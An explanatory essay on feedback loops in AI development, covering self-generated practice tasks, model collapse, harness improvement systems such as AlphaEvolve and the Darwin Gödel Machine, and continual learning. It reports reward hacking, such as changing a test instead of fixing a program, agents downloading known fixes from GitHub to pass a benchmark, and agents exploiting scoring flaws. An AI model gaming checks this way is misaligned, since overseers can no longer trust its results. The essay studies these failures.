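AI can take over some of the work of making practice material. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists several systems in which models do this for themselves. In Absolute Zero, a model invents coding problems and tries to solve them, and a program runs the code to check the answers. In other systems, a language model simulates the environment in which an agent practises. If such systems could write good tasks as fast as models mastered them, and could also supply reliable verifiers,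 general AI would have something close to self-play.

Epoch AI's interviewees named reward hacking as a top concern. A model hacks its reward when it gets the verifier to accept an attempt that doesn't do the task, for example by changing a test instead of fixing the program. Even a small error rate in the verifier can spoil the data. Suppose the verifier accepts every correct attempt and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If the model gets 10 per cent of attempts right, 31 per cent of the accepted attempts are wrong. If the model gets only 1 per cent right, 83 per cent are wrong. So the harder the task is for the model, the more accurate the verifier has to be.

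### When a model learns from its own output

Without a verifier, a model that trains on its own output can get worse, because it copies its earlier mistakes and adds new ones. Researchers call this model collapse.

A simple calculation shows how error builds up when models train on earlier models' output, and why keeping real data prevents much of it. Suppose the first model estimates an average from 100 real observations, with an expected squared error of 1 unit. It then generates 100 artificial observations, which scatter around its estimate as widely as the real ones scattered around the true average. A second model trained only on these has an expected squared error of 2 units, because its own sampling error adds to the first model's. If each later model trains only on the previous one's output, the error reaches *k* units by generation *k*.

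Now suppose that each generation instead trains on everything so far, including the original observations. The newest batch is only one of *k* batches, so its random error shifts the estimate by only 1/*k* as much. Squared errors shrink by the square of that, so the total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*k*²,

which never reaches 1.65.

| Generation | Trains only on the last model's output | Adds output to all earlier data | Adds new real data instead |
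|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

Keeping the real data stops the decline, but no later model does better than the first, because unchecked model output contains no new information about the world. Language models are far more complicated than an average, and they can also lose rare cases. A case that occurs once in a thousand observations has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 100, and a model that trains only on that sample may never produce it.

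AlphaGo Zero trained entirely on its own games and kept improving because the rules determined who won each game. A verifier can similarly check whether code is correct. If a model gets 10 per cent of its attempts right, a perfect verifier can select only those for training, so the training data is all correct even though most of the output was wrong. Whether such a loop improves or degrades a model depends more on whether the data was reliably checked than on who produced it.

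### Whether real problems are the scarce input

Some researchers doubt that practice inside a data centre can ever replace experience of the world. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the reinforcement learning researchers Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator. They have founded a company to build agents that learn from their own experience.

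Reed develops this objection into an argument against a sudden jump. Reed accepts that AI may automate AI research, but not that AI confined to a data centre would then quickly become superhuman at everything else, because getting good at most tasks takes practice on real problems. The internet contains the actual work of programming, but for most other work it contains descriptions and advice, with no record of the steps people took, for instance, to negotiate with an armed group. Reed likens training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games.

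AlphaGo Zero lends this some support. DeepMind also trained a network to predict the moves of human experts, and it predicted them better than the self-taught AlphaGo Zero did. But AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day of training.

Reed argues that even if future AI could learn from far fewer examples, that wouldn't help where there are none. If AI simulated the missing experience instead, Reed says, it would have no way to tell whether the simulation was right, and some facts, such as what customers will choose, don't exist until the customers choose. Automatic checks can mislead even in programming. According to Reed, maintainers of the software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a well-known coding test.

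AI might also invent a much better way to learn on the job and so need little preparation. Reed replies that AI would need a varied set of real problems to find out which way of learning was best. Reed concedes that an AI company could recreate parts of the economy itself, for example by building factories and having the workers wear cameras, but expects this to be slow and expensive too.

The argument, parts of which Reed calls a guess, is most convincing for work whose results are slow to appear. If a medical trial takes six months, a thousand copies of an AI can run a thousand trials at once, but they can't find out any sooner whether the first one worked. That sets a minimum generation time, which by Ord's theorem rules out a singularity but not very fast growth.

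The argument is weaker where skills transfer. If practice at games improves general reasoning, as the GlyphBench results suggest, a model may be partly prepared for tasks it has never practised. One commenter on the essay sees grokking, the sudden shift from memorising examples to solving new ones, as a reason to expect ability to generalise in steps. The commenter also expects companies to start with industries where AI is easy to introduce, so that data from real use keeps arriving. Reed makes an exception for coding and some marketing and legal work, where an AI company can be its own customer. The exception also covers much of AI research, since a company can test a new training method on its own computers.

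Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while a lack of data held back the broad ones. Measures based on coding and mathematics might then show something close to a jump, while AI's usefulness in most jobs rose only as fast as companies adopted it and learned from the results.

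AI developers may not have to wait for data on work that has already left detailed records. Reed expects organisations that hold these records to have more power than they realise, and thinks Europe's long history in science and industry has left it with many such records. A manufacturer's files may record what its engineers tried over twenty years and how each attempt turned out. An AI developer that obtained those files could train a model in a few weeks on results that took twenty years to accumulate.

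## Tools: when AI systems build what makes them more capable

Training on new data changes a model's weights. A developer can also make an AI system more capable by improving the harness, the software around the model, without changing the weights. Since AI systems can write software, they can do some of this work themselves, and the tools they build may help them build better tools.

### What a harness adds

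A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The harness carries out any commands in that output and returns the results, which the model uses to generate its next step.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to total 10,000 receipts in several currencies. Without tools, the model has to guess at the sum and rely on exchange rates from its training data. With web search it can find the current rates, and with code execution it can write a short program to add the receipts. It can save the program as a skill, a stored procedure that it loads the next time someone wants a total. A memory file can record which suppliers bill in yen. For a bigger job, the harness can run several agents, with one writing the program and another checking it.

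Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, measured how much such additions help when models write whole programs. They started with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that lets a model type commands into a computer, and added file-handling tools, compression of old messages, a to-do list, saved skills and subagents (helper agents with narrower jobs). Together the additions raised one model's score by 7.4 percentage points and another's by 6.2. File tools and subagents designed for the task were the most reliable, while compression and general-purpose subagents sometimes made results worse. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80 to 100 per cent.

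### How a better harness can look like a better model

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents* also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of a set of tasks in one harness and 34 per cent in another. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI fixes bugs in real software. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports a smaller difference from changing the model. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the later Claude Opus 4 in one harness raised the score on the full test from 49 to 73 per cent. Someone who saw only the scores could easily mistake a better harness for a new generation of model.

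Some of these differences have little to do with ability. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a harness that scored 19 per cent with a minimal connection to a test and 73 per cent with a complete one. In their own early runs, agents could use the web, and models from two families downloaded the real project's fix from GitHub, where programmers share code, in 71 per cent of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off internet access.

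Liu and Han then ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed 13 per cent of outcomes, as did rerunning the same harness. No harness was consistently the best, though the choice mattered for particular models. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and led mini-SWE-agent by 14 with another. They also cite a study of 35 successive releases of a single harness, which found no significant gain in scores, although the amount of text the model processed nearly doubled.

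These results fit together if most of the large gains come from replacing a poor harness with an adequate one. A poor harness leaves the model with abilities it can't use (an overhang), and an adequate one makes most of them usable at once. Further engineering then adds little until a new model arrives. Hu and colleagues found that complex harnesses helped weak models more than strong ones at bug fixing. On more open-ended work, though, only strong models reliably benefited from the extra complexity, so a better model may create a new overhang.

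### Using a tool and building the next one

A search engine or a currency converter gives an agent a one-time improvement. Tools form a feedback loop only if they also help the agent build more tools, as a debugger does.

Even then, the loop may soon stop accelerating. Suppose an agent needs 10 days to build its first tool, which cuts the time to build the next by 20 per cent. If the saving halves with each new tool, to 10 per cent and then 5, the building time never falls below 6.5 days. The agent would settle into a steady pace, about one and a half times as fast as at the start.

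### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, writes programs that have since made Google's own AI slightly cheaper to train. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain how it works. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which runs any version of the program and scores it. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

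1. It picks an earlier program from its database, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
2. Google's Gemini models propose edits to the chosen program.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program on easy tests, then on harder ones if it does well.
4. The program and its scores go into the database, which favours good programs but also keeps varied ones, because a mediocre program can lead to a better one later.

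The cycle can also revise some of the instructions in the prompt, but it leaves the Gemini models and the rest of AlphaEvolve alone.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which dates from 1969. Finding it took 15 successive changes to a search program. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75 per cent of the time and beat it about 20 per cent of the time. To test whether accumulation mattered, Novikov and colleagues ran a version that always started again from the original program. It did worse with the same computing power, as did a version that used only a small language model. The results therefore depended on the language model's capability as well as on stored programs.

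Google has used several of AlphaEvolve's programs in its own data centres. One assigns jobs to machines and recovers 0.7 per cent of the company's computing power, which would otherwise go unused. Another sped up a kernel, a small program that runs on the chips, by 23 per cent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. This creates a feedback loop because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, and any later model that uses the same kernel also benefits. But 1 per cent of a three-month training run is only about a day. The figures also imply that the kernel took up roughly 5 per cent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Novikov and colleagues call the gains so far "moderate" and say each round of the loop takes months.

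AlphaEvolve also needs a person to decide what counts as better. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *AlphaEvolve* (2025), most of the mathematical experiments took hours to set up. Harder problems may take longer. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

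### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) edits its own harness. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical AI that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

The system starts with one coding agent that can type commands and edit files. In each round, it picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few descendants. The agent studies records of its own attempts at the test, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, while the underlying model stays the same. The new version then tries 10 programming tasks, and if it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. The most promising versions get a longer test. The archive keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, even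 if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent could view and replace individual lines instead of whole files. It also made several attempts at each task and had a model choose the best attempt. Zhang and colleagues then ran both the starting agent and the best agent with other models, without any further search.

| Test | Model | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
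| SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | o3-mini (used in a separate search) | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The gains carried over to other models, though unevenly, and also between tests. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, but the one developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench.

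Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored no better than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the starting agent, but almost 10 points better in the improved one. The weak starting harness had hidden the difference between the models, and it also makes the loop look more powerful than it was. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8 per cent in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness written by people. The selection of tasks was different, but most of the 40-point gain probably only brought the agent up to the level of a plain, well-designed harness.

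There is still evidence of a real loop. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make every modification, progress slowed soon after the start, so the improved agents seem to have been better at making improvements. The system also made less progress without the archive, when each agent could build only on the latest version. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

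The SWE-bench search took about two weeks and produced a new agent roughly every four hours. That is far quicker than training a model, but Ord's warning that harness improvements soon run out when the model stays the same applies here. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would keep producing gains.

### Agents that change how they improve

Several later systems try to remove such limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which writes new tools for itself during a task, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by all its descendants because a high score doesn't guarantee good successors.

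*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) is the most direct test of compounding. Its system can rewrite the procedure it uses to improve itself, which was partly fixed in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The system worked simultaneously on predicting which research papers a conference would accept and on writing reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. Writing reward functions meant running training experiments without a person in charge of each one. The system also built itself a record of past scores and a memory of what had and hadn't worked, including a note that one revision had made it far too ready to accept papers.

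Zhang and colleagues then gave the system a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze its improvement procedure and let it produce 50 new agents. The best typically graded 63 per cent of solutions correctly, while the original, untrained procedure produced no improvement. The score was 62 per cent when they transferred only the improvement procedure and 10 per cent when they transferred only the agent that did the earlier tasks, so the system had learned something general about how to improve agents. However, the size of the gain is misleading, since the agents initially scored zero partly because they gave answers in the wrong format.

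If the improvements compounded, a system with this head start should pull further ahead as it keeps rewriting itself. Zhang and colleagues compared an experienced system with a fresh one over 200 rounds. The experienced system reached 64 per cent and the fresh one 61, a difference that could be due to chance. The test may have been too easy to separate them, since gains get harder near the maximum score. But so far, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence supports a faster start and not self-sustaining acceleration.

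AI agents have also begun to run experiments on AI itself. Ord cites 2026 work by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which AI ran experiments to improve AI systems step by step, but he counts it among the "minor examples" of automated research.

### Growth spurts and low ceilings

AlphaEvolve's faster kernel saved little because the rest of the training run stayed the same. Uneven help of this kind is what leads Cunningham and colleagues to expect growth spurts. In their example, the computing costs of two necessary parts add up, and AI improves only the second. If efficiency means the work done per unit of computing power, overall efficiency *A* depends on the efficiencies of the parts, *A*₁ and *A*₂, by

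1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

Say both parts start at 2, so that *A* = 1, and people have been improving each by 10 per cent a year. Then AI takes over the second part and doubles its efficiency every year, while people carry on with the first.

| Year | First part (*A*₁) | Second part (*A*₂) | Overall (*A*) | Overall growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 10% |
| 1 | 2.20 | 4 | 1.42 | 42% |
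| 2 | 2.42 | 8 | 1.86 | 31% |
| 3 | 2.66 | 16 | 2.28 | 23% |
| 4 | 2.93 | 32 | 2.68 | 18% |
| 5 | 3.22 | 64 | 3.07 | 14% |
| 6 | 3.54 | 128 | 3.45 | 12% |

Growth quadruples in the first year and then falls back towards 10 per cent, although AI never slows down. The job's efficiency ends up almost twice as high as it would have been on the old trend, and it keeps that lead. Someone who measured growth only in years 0 and 1 might conclude that an explosion had begun.

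A feedback loop doesn't necessarily rescue the spurt. Let *s* be the second part's share of the total cost, *d* the direct effect of past progress on further progress in that part, and *c* the strength of the chain from overall efficiency, through better AI, back to that progress. With the first part fixed, Cunningham and colleagues' condition for overall efficiency to keep accelerating becomes

*d* + *cs* − (1 − *s*) > 1.

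The term 1 − *s* appears because each gain in the second part matters less as that part needs fewer resources. With the invented values *d* = 0.8 and *c* = 1.6, if the two parts use equal resources, *s* is 0.5 and the left side is 1.1, so progress accelerates. Once the second part's efficiency has doubled, *s* is one third and the left side is 0.67, so progress no longer accelerates, even though AI is as helpful as before.

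A low limit on possible improvement has a similar effect. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity and each round of work removes half of the remaining waste, its speed rises by 50 per cent, then 17, then 7, and never quite reaches twice the original.

An overnight doubling would be a true discontinuity, but a modest one by the standards of AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls threefold a year through better pretraining methods, or tenfold through improvements of all kinds. At those rates, a doubling would equal about four to eight months of ordinary progress if the program accounted for all the computing power used in training, and less if it didn't.

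### When tool-building could compound

A loop that improves only the harness should therefore produce bounded jumps, because the model limits how much capability a better harness can draw out. Each jump may be over within weeks. Each new model could allow another, so measured capability might rise in a series of steps even if no tool loop ever sustained itself.

The limit is less firm if developers also train the model to use its new tools. In *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, 2026), some new harnesses performed worse than the old one with an unchanged model, though they could in principle support better performance. After further training, every one of them beat the original agent. A developer who tests new tools only on the current model could therefore reject the ones with the most potential. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that combines the two kinds of improvement, first editing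 its harness until the gains run out and then updating the model's weights. Novikov and colleagues similarly suggest training the next Gemini on what the current one achieves with AlphaEvolve's help. Each cycle would then take as long as training does but would start from a better model.

The tools would also have to improve the parts of AI development that take the most resources. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least where checking takes many, such as designing a new kind of model. If AI learned to improve the resource-intensive parts too, the spurt in the table might not fade. The tool loop would then be part of a larger loop in which AI does AI research.

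Checking could itself become the bottleneck, because agents can master a test or exploit flaws in its scoring, as models do with practice tasks. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, which tries to address this by improving agents and their evaluators together. This removes the ceiling set by a fixed test but adds a new way to fail, because if an evaluator drifts away from what people want, its scores would still show progress.

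## Learning in use and pooling it across copies

A better harness gives a model more to work with, but the model itself stays as it was when its training ended. People keep learning on the job. After six months, an accountant knows which client always pays late and which shortcut caused trouble in March. Researchers call it continual learning when an AI system learns during use and keeps what it has learned.

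In June 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in an essay that the lack of continual learning limits AI more than any lack of raw intelligence does. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building AI tools to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated the results five out of ten. The model would pick up his style during a session after he rewrote a few of its paragraphs, but would lose it by the next session. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things on their own. If AI progress stopped, Patel expected AI to eliminate less than a quarter of white-collar jobs.

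In the same essay, Patel predicts "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once they can learn on the job. Human culture pools knowledge only through years of teaching, whereas copies of one model would work in many different jobs and merge what they learned. In effect, a single AI would be learning every job at once. Patel calls the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks it could quickly make AI superintelligent in practice, even with no further progress in algorithms. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as well as a person does.

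### Where a system can keep what it learns

The method that needs the fewest resources is the memory file, in which an agent leaves notes for fresh copies of the model. Those copies miss whatever the agent left out or couldn't put into words. Patel compares this to a saxophone class in which each student plays once, writes advice for the next student and leaves. No amount of advice would let a beginner play well at the first attempt. Even in programming, Patel found that the coding agent Claude Code would undo an improvement because its summary of earlier work had left out the reason for it.

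Some models can now take more than a million tokens of text, or several long books, into account at once. If this text, called the context, includes the full record of earlier work, the model can learn from details that nobody would have thought to note down. However, the model has to process all that text, and the space runs out. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from February 2026, gives an example. If a context holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them, 500,000 remain for notes. An agent that does ten tasks a day and keeps 1,000 tokens from each fills that space in 50 days. If it keeps 100 tokens from each, it has 500 days, and by then a newer model may have arrived that can inherit the notes and shorten them.

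The third method is to train the model on its experience, which changes its weights. Weights can hold skills that are hard to describe, and the model doesn't have to reread them each time. But new training tends to destroy old abilities, a problem that researchers first described in 1989 and now call catastrophic forgetting.

A network with only two weights shows why. It multiplies its first input by *w*₁ and its second by *w*₂, then adds the results. Suppose it has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, with *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 1. Now it has to learn to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. The second input is zero, so training changes only *w*₁, which rises to 3. The network gets the new task right but now answers 4 on the old one. The weights 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but training on the new task alone leaves *w*₂ at 1.

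Mixing old examples with the new ones would help prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills as it learns new ones, and AI companies do something similar. They also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares the extra weights to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work for small changes but won't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. Researchers disagree about how hard the full problem is. On Sequoia Capital's podcast, Rich Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", while Transformer cites evidence that larger language models may forget more.

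Separate weights for each customer are also expensive to run, because a chip works efficiently when it applies one set of weights to many conversations at once. Patel estimated in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) that one large model needs more than 2,400 simultaneous streams of text to make full use of its chips. A single user of a private version might get less than a hundredth of the work from the same hardware. If learning requires changes to all the weights, large organisations could afford it long before individuals can.

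The harness can easily give one copy's notes to another, but a shared file soon fills with advice that is irrelevant to most jobs. Copying the weights of an experienced system is also easy, but passes on only what that one system learned. To combine the lessons of many copies, a developer can collect records of their work and train a shared model on them. *Thoughts on AI progress* (Patel, 2025) describes a suggestion by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents could bring what they learn back to a "hive mind" in this way. The developer would have to obtain the records and pay for repeated training, and the shared model might lose details that matter in only one workplace. Patel concedes that merging many separately updated sets of weights may be harder than updating one.

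### What a million copies learn in a day

If a million copies of an AI each work for one day, together they gather a million days of experience, or about 2,700 years. Many of them will learn the same things, so the useful total is smaller. Suppose *N* copies learn as much in a day as one copy would in *N*^*a* days. The value of pooling then depends almost entirely on the exponent *a*.

| Exponent (*a*) | A million copies pool one day | Only 100,000 of them pool it |
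|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,738 years | 274 years |
| 0.9 | 688 years | 87 years |
| 0.75 | 87 years | 15 years |
| 0.5 | 1,000 days | 316 days |
| 0.25 | 32 days | 18 days |

With an exponent of 0.5, useful learning grows as the square root of the number of copies, so a million copies working for one day learn as much as one copy would in 1,000 days. An AI could then go from beginner to experienced employee in a day, which would be a sudden jump. With an exponent of 0.25, it would gain about a month of learning in that day.

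Evidence about the exponent is thin. Patel suspects that the first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth perhaps nothing important that the others had missed. He wouldn't be surprised by a power law of the kind in the table, but he doesn't suggest an exponent. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast's website objected that many jobs have a long tail of rare problems that keep turning up. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) proposes a scaling law that relates an agent's performance to its experience, storage and computing power. But the main tests of 2026 ran single agents through a series of tasks, so they didn't measure how learning grows with the number of copies.

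In a simple model, the length of the tail determines the exponent. Suppose the *k*-th most common problem in a job occurs with frequency proportional to 1/*k*^*s*. After *n* encounters, the copies have probably met every problem that occurs more often than about once in *n*, so the number of different problems they have met grows as *n*^(1/*s*). The exponent is 0.5 if *s* = 2, and about 0.9 if *s* = 1.1, where rare problems make up much more of the work. Rare problems matter little if a person checks the AI's work, but they matter a great deal if a company wants the AI to do the whole job alone.

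In the model, with *a* = 0.5 and a million copies, the total after *t* days is 1,000√*t* days of learning. The copies add 1,000 days' worth on the first day, 414 on the second and only about 50 on the hundredth, so the total rises steeply at first but soon flattens.

With the amount learned as the level in the growth equation, this gives a loop strength of 1 − 1/*a*, which is −1 when *a* is 0.5. The loop strength is negative for any *a* below one, so a fixed number of copies can't produce self-sustaining acceleration just by sharing what they learn. The loop could still accelerate if better performance put more copies to work. If the number of copies grows as the amount learned to the power *b*, the loop strength rises to 1 − 1/*a* + *b*, which exceeds one when *b* is greater than 1/*a*. With *a* = 0.5, each doubling of the amount learned would have to more than quadruple the number of copies.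 That might happen for a while as companies adopted AI, but not once most of the suitable work used it or chips ran short. The other way the loop could accelerate is if the copies' learning sped up AI research itself.

### What agents gained from experience in 2026

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much agents improved over dozens of related problems in six kinds of work. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels, and someone reorganises the database halfway through. Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

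gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without).

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25 per cent, because it has made up 15 of the 60 points it was missing. The best result, 25.4 per cent, came from a system that kept the whole history in Claude Sonnet 4.6's context. More elaborate memory systems did worse. With GPT-5.4, keeping the whole history brought a gain of 20 per cent for $18 a run, while a system that maintained a playbook of lessons brought 9 per cent for $63. Agents often generalised wrongly from a few cases or kept conclusions that feedback had shown to be wrong.

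*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is closer to office work. It has 120 tasks, each with five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The agents could keep notes and skills throughout, but their weights stayed fixed. Even with one chance to revise failed work, the best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7 per cent of the assignments and finished 23.3 per cent of the tasks. These scores don't measure how much it learned, because an agent with an unchanging 75 per cent chance of passing each assignment it reached would score about the same. The later assignments are harder, though, so an agent with a steady pass rate could still have learned something.

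Commercial products also rely mostly on notes. *Continual Learning Exam* describes Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex as systems that store memories and skills using fixed procedures, with agents beginning to choose what to keep within them. Transformer reported in January 2026 that developers freeze leading models' weights at release, though Google lets business customers add LoRA weights to its Gemini models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seems. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026, but the results above fall well short of one.

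Methods that change the weights during use remain experimental. Titans, a design by Google researchers, adds a small memory network that updates itself whenever the input is surprising. Their later design, Hope, updates some parts of a network often and others rarely, so that the slow parts retain older knowledge. In one experiment, models learned two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang. Standard models forgot the first while learning the second, but one whose memory updated at three speeds kept nearly all of it. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that this was no breakthrough and probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". The largest version of Hope that the researchers trained from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters, roughly a thousandth of the estimated size of a leading model.

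*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion parameters used its own graded answers to identify what was going wrong, then edited its weights directly, with no training. Its accuracy on a set of new problems rose by 6.6 percentage points. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that damaged them. This method would create a feedback loop only if the edited model could then make a better edit.

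### Whether there is already an overhang

In January 2026, *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argued that a step change might be close. Today's models have more knowledge than any person and learn quickly within a context, but what they learn there doesn't carry over into their weights. The essay compares them to patients who can't form new memories and rely on notebooks. If a method like Hope could transfer that learning into the weights at full scale, models might suddenly become able to build up skill over weeks of work.

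*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Five leading agents had about 30 minutes for each of a series of machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic. One version of each agent kept its files and conversation from earlier problems, and the other started afresh every time. If lost experience were holding the agents back, the version that kept its history should have done much better.

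A quarter of the way through the time limit, the agents with experience led by an average of 24 points out of 100, but by the deadline the lead was 1.2 points and only two of the five agents were still ahead. Qin and colleagues counted an agent's score as zero until it submitted a working solution, so much of the early lead probably came from submitting sooner. Written lessons from earlier problems also changed how agents began and searched, without consistently improving their final results. In this test, experience shortened each round of work but hardly improved the final solutions. That could still speed up a feedback loop by reducing its generation time.

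This is evidence against a large overhang that better record-keeping alone could release. It doesn't rule out one that depends on changing the weights, because the agents' weights stayed fixed. Each series had only three to five problems, and for most agents Qin and colleagues made only one comparison. In their artificial problems, four of the five agents benefited more from experience on later problems than on the first, so a longer series might show a larger benefit.

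A comment on the January essay raises a different doubt. Models learn from books and documents, which rarely show someone failing, getting feedback and improving, so they may need new training data before they can learn well from experience, whatever their design. If so, some of what they need doesn't exist yet, and developers would have to build it up gradually.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's 2025 essay, points to sample efficiency, or how much a system learns from each example. He estimates that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime and that companies would soon be using 10²⁷ to train a model, enough for about 3,300 lifetimes. If AI could learn as efficiently as the best people with the same amount of computing power, vastly superhuman AI would follow almost immediately. Greenblatt expects AI to learn less efficiently, or to need far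 more computing power per example, in which case the benefits of pooling would take longer to arrive.

### How much the workarounds already deliver

The more notes and long contexts can do, the less a breakthrough in continual learning would add. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who replied to Patel in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks today's models could transform the economy even if they never learned on the job. People would redesign work around what the models do well instead of waiting for them to fit human jobs. Mowshowitz also notes that employers often train employees for years before they become profitable, and that hardly anyone has put comparable effort into an AI system. He thinks some of Patel's complaints have simple remedies. For example, a programmer can write the reason for an improvement next to the code, so that the agent sees it before making changes.

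Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, goes further and calls continual learning "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". Most people have never given a model the full record of their work. Lambert hadn't tried it either, though everything he had published in the newsletter, about 500,000 tokens, would fit in an existing model's context. He expected better tools for this in 2026 and something that feels like rapid adaptation in 2027. Plain long contexts did well in the test by Asawa and colleagues, which partly supports him, but even the best system gained only a quarter of what was possible.

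Patel no longer expects one breakthrough. By December 2025 he was comparing continual learning to learning from examples in the context, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers have been improving ever since. He expected companies to release weak versions first, and thought human-level learning might take another five to ten years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, imagines developers training models on records of real work every week and later every day. If progress takes this path, the value of AI would rise in many small steps, and the discontinuity Patel had expected would largely disappear. The programmer Vitalik Buterin is less sure that progress will be gradual, and suspects that the limitation will remain until "one day someone discovers a magic trick".

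### Who gets the experience

An AI company can pool only the experience it is allowed to use. Patel expects customers to resist, because an AI that has learned their business for months would be as hard to replace as an experienced employee, and its maker could raise the price. AI companies might respond by offering discounts to customers who share their records, or by keeping their best models from those who don't. The last column of the table suggests that the loss from refusals may be less than proportional. If nine in ten copies don't share and the exponent is 0.5, pooling still yields almost a third of what it would if every copy shared. But refusals wouldn't be random, and if every hospital refused, the shared model would learn nothing from hospital work, even if many shops took part.

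Patel's views on whether the leading company would pull away have shifted. In December 2025 he doubted it, because earlier advantages, such as records of users' chats, had done little to reduce competition. Rivals seemed to catch up by hiring each other's staff, hearing rumours or reverse-engineering products. By August 2026 he expected the rewards of being ahead to grow, since the best model would attract the most difficult work and learn the most from it. Both positions can be right if rivals can copy a method but not the experience gathered with it. Competition also wouldn't prevent a jump in AI as a whole, because if every company copied the method within months, they would all improve together.

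Continual learning might also make progress look less like a series of jumps to outsiders, because a company whose models learn mainly from customers would have reason to release them earlier. According to Patel, Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for four months before releasing it to the public in June 2026. A company that relied on customers for learning would lose four months of experience by waiting that long. A model that changes every day also has no final version to test before release, so Patel suggests that any government inspections should be monthly or quarterly.

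### Bad habits also spread

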